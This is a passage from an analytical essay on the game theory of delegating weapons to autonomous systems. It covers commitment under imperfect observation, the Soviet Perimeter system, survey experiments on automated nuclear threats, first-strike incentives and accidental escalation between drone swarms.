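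### Choosing first when the rival sees badly

Poor visibility also affects a side that wants its choice to be seen. In the earlier games, a side that visibly chose first could influence its rival's choice, by delegating in chicken or by keeping human control in a stag hunt. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) argues that this advantage disappears if the rival observes the first move with even slight error.

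Bagwell used two competing firms, a leader that chooses how much to produce and a follower that responds. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (Oechssler and Schlag, 1997) gives the payoffs in simple numbers, with the leader's payoff listed first in each pair.

| Leader's choice | Follower produces little | Follower produces more |
|---|---|---|
| Produce a lot | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Produce a moderate amount | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

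If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, the leader produces a lot. The follower's best reply is then to produce little, and the leader earns 2. If neither sees the other's choice, the leader does better with a moderate amount whatever the follower does, and both earn 1.

Now suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's choice that is wrong 1 percent of the time. If the follower expected the leader always to produce a lot, it would treat a report of moderate production as an error and still produce little. The leader could then produce a moderate amount without any response and earn 3 instead of 2, so always producing a lot cannot be an equilibrium. The only equilibrium in *pure strategies*, in which neither firm chooses at random, is the one in which both earn 1, exactly as if the follower had seen nothing.

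Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, explain that in general, when the second player sees the first player's choice with slight noise, the pure-strategy equilibria are the same as when both choose at once. A stag hunt over delegating to weapons therefore again has an equilibrium in which both sides delegate, even if one side kept human control first and tried to show it. In chicken, a government that delegates first may still get its way, but it can no longer count on this, because its rival may be just as determined and disregard what its own spies report.

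Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's claim depends on excluding *mixed strategies*, in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities. They showed that his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the leader's preferred outcome when the noise is small. With 1 percent noise, the leader produces a lot 99 percent of the time. A report of moderate production is then equally likely to be true or false, so the follower has reason to take it seriously and about half the time responds by producing more. This is enough to keep the leader producing a lot most of the time, and the leader earns about 1.99.

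When Huck and Müller had students play a similar game for money, the results supported van Damme and Hurkens. With 1 percent noise, 19 of the 20 first movers were using their advantage by the fifth round. With 10 percent noise, only 7 of 20 did so in the first round, but 14 did by the fifth. Second movers mostly believed the report they received and responded to it, and first movers learned to rely on that. Theoretical work is less favourable to the first mover. Oechssler and Schlag studied how populations of players might learn the game and found that, under most of the learning processes they considered, the first mover can end up with no advantage, and typically does. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that even a small cost of looking can remove the advantage when players are fully rational, because a second mover who is sure what the first mover has done won't pay to check, and the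 first mover can then do something else. The advantage returns when players are less than perfectly rational.

For delegation, how often reports are wrong may matter more than this dispute. With Oechssler and Schlag's numbers, the equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens defend exists only if fewer than a quarter of the reports are wrong. If more are wrong, the leader would do better with moderate production even if the follower believed every report. A spy who has to infer a drone's software setting from its behaviour under jamming may well be wrong that often. A state that wants its restraint or its delegation to influence a rival therefore has to make that choice much easier to see.

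### Waiting with the switch off

How long a side with a latent capability can safely wait depends on whether it would notice that its adversary had delegated. Suppose that in the stag hunt, a waiting side that notices switches a little late and gets −4.5, instead of the −4 it would have got by delegating at once. If it doesn't notice, it gets −6. Let *p* be the chance that the adversary delegates and *q* the chance of noticing if it does. Leaving false alarms aside, waiting is better than delegating at once as long as *p* is below 1/(3 − 1.5*q*).

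| Chance of noticing | Wait if *p* is below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 100% | 67% |

A side that would always notice when its adversary delegates can therefore wait, even if the adversary has more likely than not done so. Software that lets a side switch quickly to autonomous weapons is no use if that side would never notice. Since the adversary can use the same kind of software to switch just as quickly and quietly, ministers who pay for it should probably spend at least as much on finding out when to use it. False alarms make waiting less attractive, because a side that switches by mistake takes on the drawbacks of delegating and gives its adversary a reason to delegate too.

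The switch also gives the rival less warning. If a state has to write new software, test it and retrain its troops before it can delegate, foreign analysts may have months to notice. If the software is already installed, they could detect only the order to use it. They then have to estimate how likely it is that the state has already delegated and how likely it is to do so during the next crisis. They might put the first probability at 10 percent and the second at 40. In the stag hunt, a rival that acts on the first estimate keeps human control, while one that acts on the second delegates before the crisis starts.

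This matters less for a ship's gun than for drones that can search for a neighbour's launchers.

A state could make its switch less alarming by making it slower, for instance by keeping the targeting software off its drones until technicians install it at a depot. Foreign analysts would have more to look for, but the state would also respond later if its adversary switched first. If switching late left it with −5 rather than −4.5, even a side certain to notice should wait only while *p* was below one half, instead of two thirds.

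## Does delegating first deter an adversary?

A slow switch reassures an adversary because the state that owns it can still change its mind. But an adversary may attack a state that it expects to hold its fire, so the state may be better able to deter an attack through *commitment*, which means giving up its freedom to back down.

Suppose country A has an outpost on a disputed reef, and country B is thinking of landing troops there. If A's guns fire on the landing, the two countries will fight a naval war that does each of them more harm than the reef is worth. If B stays away, each country's payoff is 0, a number chosen only for illustration.

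| If B lands | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A holds its fire | −3 | 2 |
| A fires | −6 | −5 |

An officer on the reef who thinks about the consequences will hold fire, since −3 is better than −6. B can work this out, so it lands. But suppose A sets its guns to fire by themselves at any armed vessel within 5 kilometres and gives up the means to stop them. B now gets −5 if it lands and 0 if it stays away, so it stays away. A keeps the reef without a war because it has committed in advance to firing, which its officer would have refused to do.

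Landing is worth 2 − 7*r* to B, where *r* is the chance that the guns will fire, so B should stay away once *r* exceeds two sevenths, or about 29 percent. An officer with a 10 percent chance of firing wouldn't deter B, but guns with an 80 percent chance would.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained this logic in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Once a threat has failed, both sides want to avoid the punishment, and the threatened side knows this. For maximum credibility, Schelling (1980) therefore advises leaving "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion". He also advises tying the threat to visible acts instead of intentions, even if the line is somewhat arbitrary. Machines are suited to such threats because a sensor can detect whether a boat is within 5 kilometres but not whether its captain is hostile.

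For the guns to deter B, B must know about them, believe that nobody will override them, and have time to turn back. Turning back must also keep B safe, since B gains little by respecting the line if the guns often fire at boats outside it. If such mistakes start a war in 10 percent of crises, A loses an average of 0.6 per crisis. A is still better off with the guns if B would otherwise have been certain to land, because A would then have lost 3. But if there was only a 5 percent chance that B would land, A's expected loss without the guns was 0.15, so the guns make A worse off.

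Schelling notes that when the only threatened punishment is a large one, an adversary can advance in small steps that never trigger it. B might anchor a survey ship 6 kilometres from the reef, and then send unarmed fishing boats inside the line. Schelling also describes a game in which whoever commits first wins, but if both players commit by mistake, they lock themselves into an outcome that neither wanted. If B had already launched a robotic landing force that it couldn't recall, A's guns would start the war that A intended them to prevent.

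Delegating first may deter an attack without deterring the adversary from delegating too. A's automated guns discourage B from landing, but B may still respond by automating its own. That would be B's best reply in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, but in a game of chicken, the first side to delegate discourages its rival from doing the same.

Delegating to most weapons that select their own targets is a weak commitment because their owners can take back control. A captain can turn off a ship's automatic mode, and an adversary who knows this may bet that the captain will. The latent capability that Carns wants for Britain is a weak commitment for the same reason, and it appeals to ministers who want to be able to change their minds. A government could make delegation harder to undo by sending drones beyond the range of its own radios. This would make the threat more believable, but the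 government couldn't call the drones off if it had misread the situation.

### Perimeter

The best-known attempt to automate retaliation is Perimeter, a Soviet nuclear command system also known as the Dead Hand. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) describes how it worked, drawing on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who helped build it. Once a high official switched it on in a crisis, the system monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one, it checked whether any link to the general staff still worked. If one did, the system shut down after 15 minutes to an hour without further signs of attack. If none did, it transferred the authority to launch to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker. That person could then fire command missiles, which would fly over the country and radio launch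 orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

Accounts differ on how much people had to do. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system, and gave people a smaller role in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993). He wrote that the general staff would send part of the unlock codes to a radio station in advance. A small team there would carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and the apparatus would do everything else, including putting together the launch order. In a test on 13 November 1984, the station sent an order to a command missile, which flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to a long-range missile there, which then launched from its silo and flew towards Kamchatka, on the Pacific coast.

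Yarynich told Thompson that the people in the bunker *can* launch, not that they must, and that the high command had rejected earlier designs without humans. *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race* describes how Soviet leaders reconsidered a fully automatic system and left the decision to three duty officers. Few details of the system are public even now, according to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*.

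This disagreement matters because humans still control the threat if the officers in the bunker can refuse to carry it out. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do there, he replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button." But a nuclear threat can deter even if retaliation is quite unlikely. If an attacker would gain 2 from a first strike and lose 1,000 from retaliation, a 0.2 percent chance of retaliation is enough.

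Perimeter couldn't have deterred the United States, because the Soviets kept it secret. American intelligence tracked the missiles in the 1984 test but saw nothing unusual about the test. George Shultz, secretary of state for most of Reagan's presidency, told Thompson that he had never heard of Perimeter, and the lead Soviet arms negotiator hadn't either.

It's less clear whether Perimeter would have met the other conditions if the Soviets had announced it. Americans might not have believed them. When Thompson told former CIA director James Woolsey about the system years later, Woolsey said he hoped the Soviets had been "more sensible than that". An attacker would at least have had plenty of time to comply, since it only had to refrain from attacking.

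Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviets' own leaders. After the United States put accurate Pershing II missiles in Germany in 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and impact. A leader who doubted the warning but feared losing the ability to retaliate might have launched anyway. With Perimeter switched on, that leader could wait to see whether anything exploded. Both men had reason to make the system look good, but its design fits their account, because it was built to respond to explosions rather than to a warning alone. The Soviets also feared that the United States would find a way to disable Perimeter.

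The United States relied more on people. It kept crews in the air with the authority to launch a retaliatory strike and, according to Thompson, told the Soviets all about them. Blair (2014) attributes the difference to political culture. American presidents gave generals and admirals conditional launch authority, whereas Soviet leaders, who wanted central control, automated retaliation rather than give their officers the same power. This supports Robert Work's view that rulers who distrust their officers will be drawn to machines. But if Yarynich is right, Soviet leaders were also willing to leave the final decision to a junior officer in a bunker.

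### An automated threat to Britain

Because there are so few real cases, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, used survey experiments to test whether automation makes a nuclear threat more credible. Respondents first read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. This version didn't mention a nuclear response. They then read a second version, in which Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. Some respondents were told that Putin would order the launch himself, and the others that an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

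Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment twice on the British public. In the first survey, they told respondents explicitly that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision. They removed that sentence and the matching one about Putin from the second survey to make the test harder. They then used the milder wording with members of Parliament, who read both kinds of nuclear threat in random order.

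The explicit threats worked better than the vague warning in all three surveys. In the first, the share of respondents who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 percent with the vague warning to 56 percent with an explicit threat. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 percent. Among MPs, the automated threat reduced support by 13.3 percentage points compared with the vague warning.

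Comparing the automated threat with the one that Putin would carry out himself is a better test of commitment, because both are explicit.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 0.56 points higher, not significant |
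| Support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, not significant | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived risk of a launch by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Higher | 1.61 points higher, not significant |

In the first survey, the share of people who strongly opposed crossing the line rose from 10.9 percent to 20 percent when the threat was automated. But neither greater credibility nor greater reluctance to cross the line appears clearly in all three surveys. With the milder wording, the public found the automated threat more credible, but their willingness to cross the line didn't clearly change. MPs were less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated, though they didn't find it significantly more credible.

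Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, especially since nobody can bargain with one. MPs may also have thought that an unprecedented automated threat gave them a better excuse to back down. The result is somewhat fragile, however. Automation changed MPs' answers by 0.18 on the survey's seven-point scale, and the test covered only a change in the predicted direction. Allowing for a change in either direction would raise the probability of getting such a result by chance from about 4 percent to about 8 percent.

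The survey answers about mistaken launches are a bigger problem for the commitment argument. In the first survey, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line, but it raised the perceived risk of a mistaken launch by more than that if NATO didn't. At face value, respondents found the automated threat more frightening but had no more reason to comply with it. MPs put the chance of nuclear use under the automated threat at 39.1 percent if NATO crossed the line and 28.2 percent if it didn't, so they expected compliance to remove only about 11 points of risk. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents could help the side making the threat. That would work only if the other side thinks backing down will make it safer.

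In the first survey, explicit nuclear threats of both kinds also made the public see Russia as more dangerous, and made them more willing to raise defence spending significantly and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Automating the threat didn't significantly add to these effects. A state that gets its way in a crisis by making such threats might therefore face a better-armed rival a few years later.

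### From nuclear launch to a ship's gun

Schwartz and Horowitz say their result may suggest something about conventional weapons, but leave the question to future research. There are reasons to expect a weaker effect. Automation makes a nuclear threat more believable because an adversary may doubt that any leader would choose to carry out a threat that could be suicidal. Nobody doubts that a frigate will shoot at an incoming missile. An automatic gun may still deter an attack on the frigate, but by making the attack less likely to succeed, which strategists call *deterrence by denial*, as opposed to deterrence by the threat of punishment.

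Commitment matters more when a person might well hold fire, as on the reef or when an unidentified aircraft flies towards a ship in peacetime. Even then, the survey may overstate the effect, because respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the Russian system was on. An adversary facing conventional weapons usually has no such confirmation, and Bagwell's work suggests that a commitment can weaken if others' observation of it is even slightly unreliable.

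Conventional threats do have one advantage, in that an adversary can test them at little risk. B could send an empty boat towards the reef to see whether the guns fire. Schelling recommends breaking a large threat into a series of smaller ones, because carrying out the first few makes the rest believable. A nuclear power can't do this with an automated launch system, but a navy could sink a few empty boats without starting a war, although it couldn't be certain that they were empty.

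### What sending robots says about resolve

Autonomous weapons may also weaken deterrence, because a government that sends them risks few of its own people. The British-led NATO force in Estonia is a *tripwire* force. It is too small to stop a large invasion, but an invader would have to kill British soldiers, and the British public would then demand a response. If Britain replaced the soldiers with autonomous guns, Russia could destroy the guns without killing anyone. The guns might fire back without the British government's approval, but the government would still choose whether to go to war, and it might decide that losing some guns wasn't worth one.

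*Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (Sterbenz and Trager, 2019) examines when a state can still send a believable message with cheap weapons. A state is willing to fight if *pv* − *c* is positive, where *p* is its chance of winning, *v* is the value of what it would win, and *c* is the cost of the war. Only the state knows its *v* and *c*, so it can bluff. A costly signal, such as mobilising an army, helps expose bluffers because a state that doesn't intend to fight won't pay for it. Sending drones costs so little that a bluffer might do it too.

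The effect depends on whether the adversary can hit back. The table gives two invented examples. Most of the cost of a war against a weak adversary comes from deploying one's own forces, and autonomous weapons make that much cheaper. In a war against an equal, most of the cost comes from damage the enemy inflicts, and autonomous weapons reduce that very little.

| Adversary | *p* | *v* | *c* without autonomous weapons | *pv* − *c* | *c* with them | *pv* − *c* |
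|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much weaker | 0.9 | 5 | 5 | −0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Equal | 0.5 | 10 | 6 | −1 | 5.5 | −0.5 |

A weaker adversary should take drones at its border seriously. The stronger state risks little by sending them, but it would also risk little in a war, so it is now willing to fight one. An equal adversary can dismiss the same drones as a bluff because the war would still be ruinous. Sterbenz and Trager therefore expect evenly matched rivals to keep risking soldiers' lives to show resolve, and they think doing so will become a stronger signal as it becomes rarer. Sending autonomous weapons is therefore a poor way for one great power to show resolve to another.

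Even in a lopsided dispute, words alone reveal little about what a very strong state will fight for, because it risks little by making a demand. Sterbenz and Trager expect such states to rely more on their reputation for following through. This can lead to unwanted wars, because neither side can then back down without damaging its reputation.

### Cheaper wars

The first row of the table also shows how autonomous weapons could cause wars. Before the stronger state had them, it would have left the dispute alone, because fighting was worth −0.5 to it. The weapons raise that value to 2.5, which gives the state a reason to make threats and carry them out. Sterbenz and Trager expect such states to pursue disputes that were previously not quite worth fighting over. They suggest that drones may already have made America more willing to intervene in places such as Pakistan and Yemen.

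That example also shows that delegation is only part of the problem. They count 568 American drone strikes between 2002 and 2015 with no pilot casualties, but the pilots were safe because they flew the drones from a distance. A state can protect its soldiers this way and still have a person approve every attack. Delegation reduces the burden of fighting further only if it requires fewer operators or keeps weapons useful under jamming.

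Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, argues that wars between machines will be cheaper to fight, and therefore more frequent but less decisive. Wars often start because rivals disagree about who would win or who would bear more pain, and fighting gives them information about both. A battle between two robot armies would show which army was better, but not how much either country was willing to suffer, unless the machines were expensive compared with what was at stake. The loser could build more robots and try again.

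Gartzke illustrates this with an episode of *Star Trek* in which two planets replace bombing with a computer simulation, and the citizens whom the computer counts as dead report to disintegration booths. The simulated war shows only how much each side will endure, whereas a robot war would show only which side has the better weapons. A government that wanted to force a concession would then have to hurt its adversary in some other way, and Gartzke fears that it would be more tempted to attack civilians. Removing soldiers from the front might therefore just mean that civilians die instead.

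No war has yet tested this, because armies still put people on the battlefield. Drones in Ukraine have made attacking safer for their pilots, but the drones' targets are mostly people and the vehicles that carry them.

*Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a RAND dissertation submitted in August 2023, uses game theory to model a confrontation between two major powers over a third country. It finds that autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving the prospects of success, reducing the economic costs of war, or increasing its political benefits. None of these effects is guaranteed, but each would give America's competitors slightly more reason to attack a third country.

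The formula *pv* − *c* roughly shows why each effect could be enough on its own to make attacking worthwhile. Suppose an aggressor has an even chance (*p*) of winning a prize worth 10 (*v*) at a cost of 6 (*c*), so attacking is worth −1. Autonomous weapons could raise its chance of winning to 65 percent, cut the cost to 4.5, or bring political benefits that raise the value of the prize to 13. Any one of these changes would make attacking worth 0.5.

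The dissertation found that robotic technology had no significant influence on Russians' support for military intervention in a proposed scenario, while moral arguments had the most influence. This suggests that sending robots doesn't increase public support for a war, at least in Russia. But a null result doesn't prove that there is no effect, and a government may care about a war's losses even if its citizens don't.

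The dissertation advises the United States to deter aggression by using technology to improve its chances of winning and to make mobilisation cheaper, but not to concentrate on making the fighting cheaper. Improving the chances of winning is deterrence by denial, and it requires delegation only where human approval would lower those chances. The advice on mobilisation seems to conflict with Sterbenz and Trager's view that cheap mobilisation is a weak signal between equals, but both could be right. If the United States can send weapons to a threatened country quickly and cheaply, it is more likely to send them, but an aggressor learns less from their arrival about whether the United States will stay once Americans start to die.

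## Can delegation on both sides turn a crisis into war?

Two governments can end up at war even if both would rather keep the peace. One may attack deliberately because it believes the other is about to, a danger known as first-strike pressure. Or their weapons may start shooting at each other without any political leader having decided to fight, which is inadvertent escalation. People who warn about autonomous weapons often conflate the two, but their causes differ. Inadvertent escalation starts with a mistake, whereas first-strike pressure depends on how much damage each side's forces can do to the other's, so even weapons that work perfectly can create it.

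### The fear of surprise attack

Schelling imagines a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise at night and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would like the burglar to leave, but either may shoot for fear that the other is about to, and each knows that the other has the same fear. Rival armed forces are in this position whenever the side that attacks first does much better than the side that waits.

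Suppose a country loses nothing if there is peace, *F* if it strikes first, and *S* if the enemy strikes first. It still loses something by striking first because the enemy hits back with whatever survives. Let *p* now be the probability that the enemy is about to attack. The country loses *pS* on average if it waits and *F* if it strikes, so it does better to strike if *p* exceeds *F*/*S*. If *F* is 40 and *S* is 100, the threshold is 40 percent.

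*The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) calls this threshold the "critical risk". Ellsberg, a RAND economist writing about American and Soviet nuclear forces, wanted it to be as high as possible on both sides. A country with a low critical risk might attack in response to the ambiguous signs that any warning system occasionally produces.

The numbers in the table are invented, but they show that delegation can push the threshold either way.

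| Situation | *F* | *S* | Strike if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| The enemy can attack at machine speed | 40 | 160 | 25% |
| Both sides can attack at machine speed | 25 | 160 | 16% |
| Automated defences protect this side's forces | 40 | 50 | 80% |
| Automated defences protect both sides' forces | 50 | 50 | 100%, so never |

In the third row, *F* falls because the country's first strike now destroys more of the forces the enemy would use to hit back. In the last row, *F* rises because most of the enemy's forces survive, and the country has no reason to strike even if it is certain that an attack is coming.

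A defence can also make it safer for its owner to attack. If the defence stops most of the weak retaliation that follows a successful first strike, *F* might fall to 20. With *S* at 50, the threshold returns to 40 percent. Altmann and Sauer list missile defence among the developments that threatened stability during the Cold War, and the superpowers agreed to limit it.

Altmann and Sauer expect swarms of small autonomous drones to lower the threshold, because they could arrive from many directions at once and would be hard to stop. Each drone might carry a payload of only a few hundred grams, enough to damage an antenna or a sensor, or to kill a political leader. Even if an attacker had little confidence that such a swarm could disarm a nuclear power, the possibility would make nuclear rivals more nervous, which would also raise *p*.

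Ellsberg analyzed a deployment that would do both kinds of harm: missiles that the United States was considering placing at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The Soviet Union could destroy them in a surprise attack, so they would add little to American retaliation, but they would add a good deal to an American first strike. Soviet leaders would have more reason to expect an attack and more to lose by waiting for it. Attack drones parked on an open airfield near a border would probably have the same effect, whether people or software choose their targets.

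Weapons that can survive an attack, by contrast, reduce the incentive to strike first. Schelling compares the nuclear balance to a gunfight in the Old West, where either man could kill the other and so each had reason to draw first. If both were sure to live long enough to shoot back with good aim, neither would gain anything by drawing first, and both could wait to see whether an alarm was false. Autonomy could help provide this assurance. If drones hidden in forests could fight on after an attack destroyed their headquarters and radio links, an attacker would have less to gain. Perimeter's builders made a similar argument for automating nuclear retaliation. But drones that can retaliate without a headquarters can also attack first, and a rival has to guess whether they are meant for retaliation or a first strike.

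Fast conventional weapons could also put pressure on nuclear forces. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes the fear that a country could lose a conventional war before its leaders had time to think about nuclear weapons. Leaders who feared this might prepare to launch as soon as radar detected an attack, or authorize commanders in advance to launch. Horowitz also gives the counterargument that nuclear planners already assume conventional fighting may go badly and leave them short of time, and that a quick defeat on the ground doesn't by itself remove a country's ability to retaliate. This counterargument is weaker if conventional and nuclear forces share command networks, because an attack on one may then disable the other.

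### Does the fear feed on itself?

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) found that the danger between two sides that calculate rationally generally doesn't grow with each round of suspicion, even if A fears B, and B knows this and therefore fears A.

Suppose each side should strike first if the chance of being attacked is above 40 percent, and everyone knows that each has a 20 percent chance of attacking irrationally, through madness or accident. Neither should strike, and since each can see this, neither has to fear a deliberate attack. Now suppose B's chance of an irrational attack is 45 percent. A should strike in self-defence. B can foresee this, so B should strike too, even though it would have waited if A had. The probability of a deliberate attack therefore jumps from zero to one instead of rising gradually.

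Fear of attack spirals when both sides rely on imperfect warning systems. Such a system can miss an attacking aircraft or mistake a seagull for one. Unless a side improves its equipment, it can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. A side that is more afraid of attack will accept more false alarms, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear, so it accepts more false alarms too.

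Suppose each side has a 2 percent chance of attacking by mistake in a calm week, and this rises by half of whatever chance it sees of the other side doing the same. Both chances settle at 4 percent, since 4 is 2 plus half of 4. If each side adds nine tenths of the other's chance instead, they settle at 20 percent, and if each adds all of it, they keep rising. Warning equipment that is fairly safe between calm rivals can therefore be very dangerous when each side reacts strongly to the risk it sees in the other.

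The rule an autonomous weapon uses to judge whether it is under attack is a warning system of this kind. Suppose a navy normally lets its uncrewed boats return fire when their software estimates at least a 95 percent chance of an attack, and lowers this to 80 percent in a tense week. Frightened sailors also become quicker to shoot, but a change in a software setting affects every boat at once, and the rival cannot see it. Schelling noted this difficulty with any agreement to be less trigger-happy, because the criteria for a future decision are not visible in the equipment. He suggested that a rich country might even do well to pay for improvements to its adversary's warning system.

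### A false alarm between two swarms

A crisis can escalate by accident even if neither side wants to strike first. Altmann and Sauer describe a severe political crisis in which two swarms of autonomous weapons operate close together. An attack at that range would arrive almost at once, so the control software has to react to signs of one within a fraction of a second, either by evading or by firing back before it loses its weapons. But the software might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, misread a sudden turn by the other side, or malfunction.

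If two groups of uncrewed boats were shadowing each other from two kilometres away, a missile flying at 300 metres per second would cross the gap in less than seven seconds.

1. Sunlight flashes off a window, and the software on one of A's boats classifies it as a possible launch. Its rule for a single sign of attack is to turn sharply and point its radar at the source.
2. B's software detects a sharp turn and a targeting radar. Its rule for two signs together is to move into firing positions.
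3. A's software now has a possible launch and a hostile manoeuvre, which is enough for it to fire.
4. B's boats detect real missiles and fire back.

Each rule looks sensible on its own, and after the first error each group responds correctly to what the other does. An engineer who tested A's boats against imitation targets might never find the problem, because it arises only when the two sets of rules interact. Altmann and Sauer point out that rivals cannot test or practise such encounters together.

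Leys doubts that experience will solve this. A more adaptable enemy could exploit a perfectly predictable weapon, so designers have reason to leave some uncertainty in its behaviour. Both sides also keep replacing their software, so lessons from an encounter between two versions may not apply to the next ones. He adds that a weapon might adopt a strategy of shooting first that its commanders had not foreseen. That is more likely in software that learns its tactics than in a gun that follows fixed rules.

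### How small errors add up

A weapon that almost never attacks by mistake may still do so if it meets the other side often enough. Suppose the chance of a false attack is 1 in 10,000 at each encounter. The chance of getting through 10,000 encounters without one is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37 percent. The chance of at least one false attack is therefore about 63 percent.

| Encounters | One error in 10,000 | One error in 100,000 |
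|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 26% |

If 100 boats each met a foreign vessel once a day, they would reach 10,000 encounters in 100 days. Crewed ships also meet foreign vessels, and tired or frightened sailors make errors too, so the number of encounters is an argument against delegation only if machines err more often than people would or meet the other side more often. More frequent encounters seem likely, since governments buy cheap uncrewed vessels in order to have many of them.

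The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but boats with the same software may all misread the same flash. In the extreme case, where boats always go wrong in groups of a hundred, the 10,000 encounters would amount to only 100 separate chances of an error, and the probability of any false attack would fall from 63 percent to about 1 percent. But any false attack would then involve a hundred boats firing together, which the other side would find very hard to tell from a planned offensive.

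### From incident to war

In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) complained that novelists had been more explicit than analysts about how an accidental war would come about. The details matter because a mistaken shot leads to war only if several other things happen. The shot has to do serious damage, and the victim has to shoot back. The exchange then has to spread faster than political leaders can stop it, or the leaders have to decide to carry on.

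Suppose that when people control the weapons, one false attack in five does serious damage, the victim shoots back in a quarter of those cases, and one exchange in ten escalates to war. Then one false attack in 200 leads to war. If both sides delegate, the victim's weapons always shoot back after serious damage, and three exchanges in ten escalate to war because more weapons join in before anyone can intervene. False attacks are no more frequent than before, but 12 in 200 now lead to war.

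With these invented numbers, the harm from delegation comes after the first shot. A navy could therefore remove much of the danger by keeping people in charge of what its forces do after that shot. It could still let a ship's gun shoot down missiles by itself, because the gun protects the ship without attacking the vessel that fired.

Altmann and Sauer limit their warning similarly, saying that the escalation they describe would not arise if only one side had autonomous weapons, since it comes from two sets of machines reacting to each other. In the four-case model, this danger is *e*, which a side suffers only when both have delegated. If *e* is large, matching an adversary's delegation creates a risk that was absent when only the adversary had delegated.

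Political leaders can't be fully relied on to stop escalation either. Schelling argues that even an orderly government with cool-headed leaders makes decisions imperfectly in a crisis. A hurried decision may depend on who happens to be in the room, and a person acting on delegated authority may not decide as the president and cabinet would have. He was writing about officers, who can at least notice that the political situation has changed since they received their orders. An autonomous weapon may not.

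### Stock markets, Petrov and the Patriot

No two rival swarms are known to have met in a crisis, so writers on the subject rely on analogies. They often cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices on the New York Stock Exchange collapsed. According to Altmann and Sauer, high-speed computer trading played an essential part. Leys attributes such crashes to trading programs that lock one another into a cycle of selling too quickly for people to realise what is happening. In a slower case from 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs drove an out-of-print biology textbook up to $23.7 million on Amazon over several weeks. Nobody bought the book, and one of the sellers eventually stepped in.

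These cases show that two programs can escalate in response to each other even when neither is faulty, but they are weak evidence of how often weapons would do so. They also did little or no harm, for reasons that may not apply at sea. Stock markets have circuit breakers, rules that suspend trading when prices move too far, and an authority that imposes them on every trader. Altmann and Sauer stress that states have no such authority over them.

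A state could still design its own weapons to limit automatic escalation. Its boats might be allowed to fire once in self-defence and then have to withdraw until a person confirmed that the attack was real. This would interrupt the automatic exchange of fire between the two groups of boats even if the other side had no similar rule. But an enemy who knew the rule could provoke the first shot and then attack while the boats were withdrawing, so a navy would have to accept more risk in battle to reduce the risk of escalation in a crisis.

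Stanislav Petrov's case seems to show the value of a human in the loop. In 1983 he was the watch officer when the Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American nuclear attack. He told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the system. That may be an overstatement, because other people would still have had to decide to launch. Altmann and Sauer mention false alarms on both sides, with causes ranging from sunlight reflected off clouds, as in Petrov's case, to training tapes accidentally loaded into the warning system. In every case people checked the warning again and did not launch.

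They could do so because they had time. A ballistic missile takes 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and a bomber takes hours, but an officer with seven seconds can't check anything. Petrov's example is therefore a strong argument for keeping people in decisions that take minutes, such as whether to retaliate against a country, but a weak argument for having them approve each shot from a ship's gun.

Having people present isn't enough to stop an automated weapon from attacking the wrong target. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Horowitz blames false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe. Leys adds that the army had trained operators to trust the software when a threat required them to react faster than a person can.

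Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine's judgement over better evidence *automation bias*. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people monitored instruments either alone or with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In a crisis, an officer with such an aid might approve the same mistaken attack that the machine would have made alone.

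The Patriot deaths don't show whether such errors lead to escalation, though. The victims were allies in a war that had already begun, and their governments had good reason to accept that the attacks were accidents. If a battery had shot down a rival's aircraft in peacetime, the rival might not have believed it was an accident.

### Are armed forces too cautious for this?

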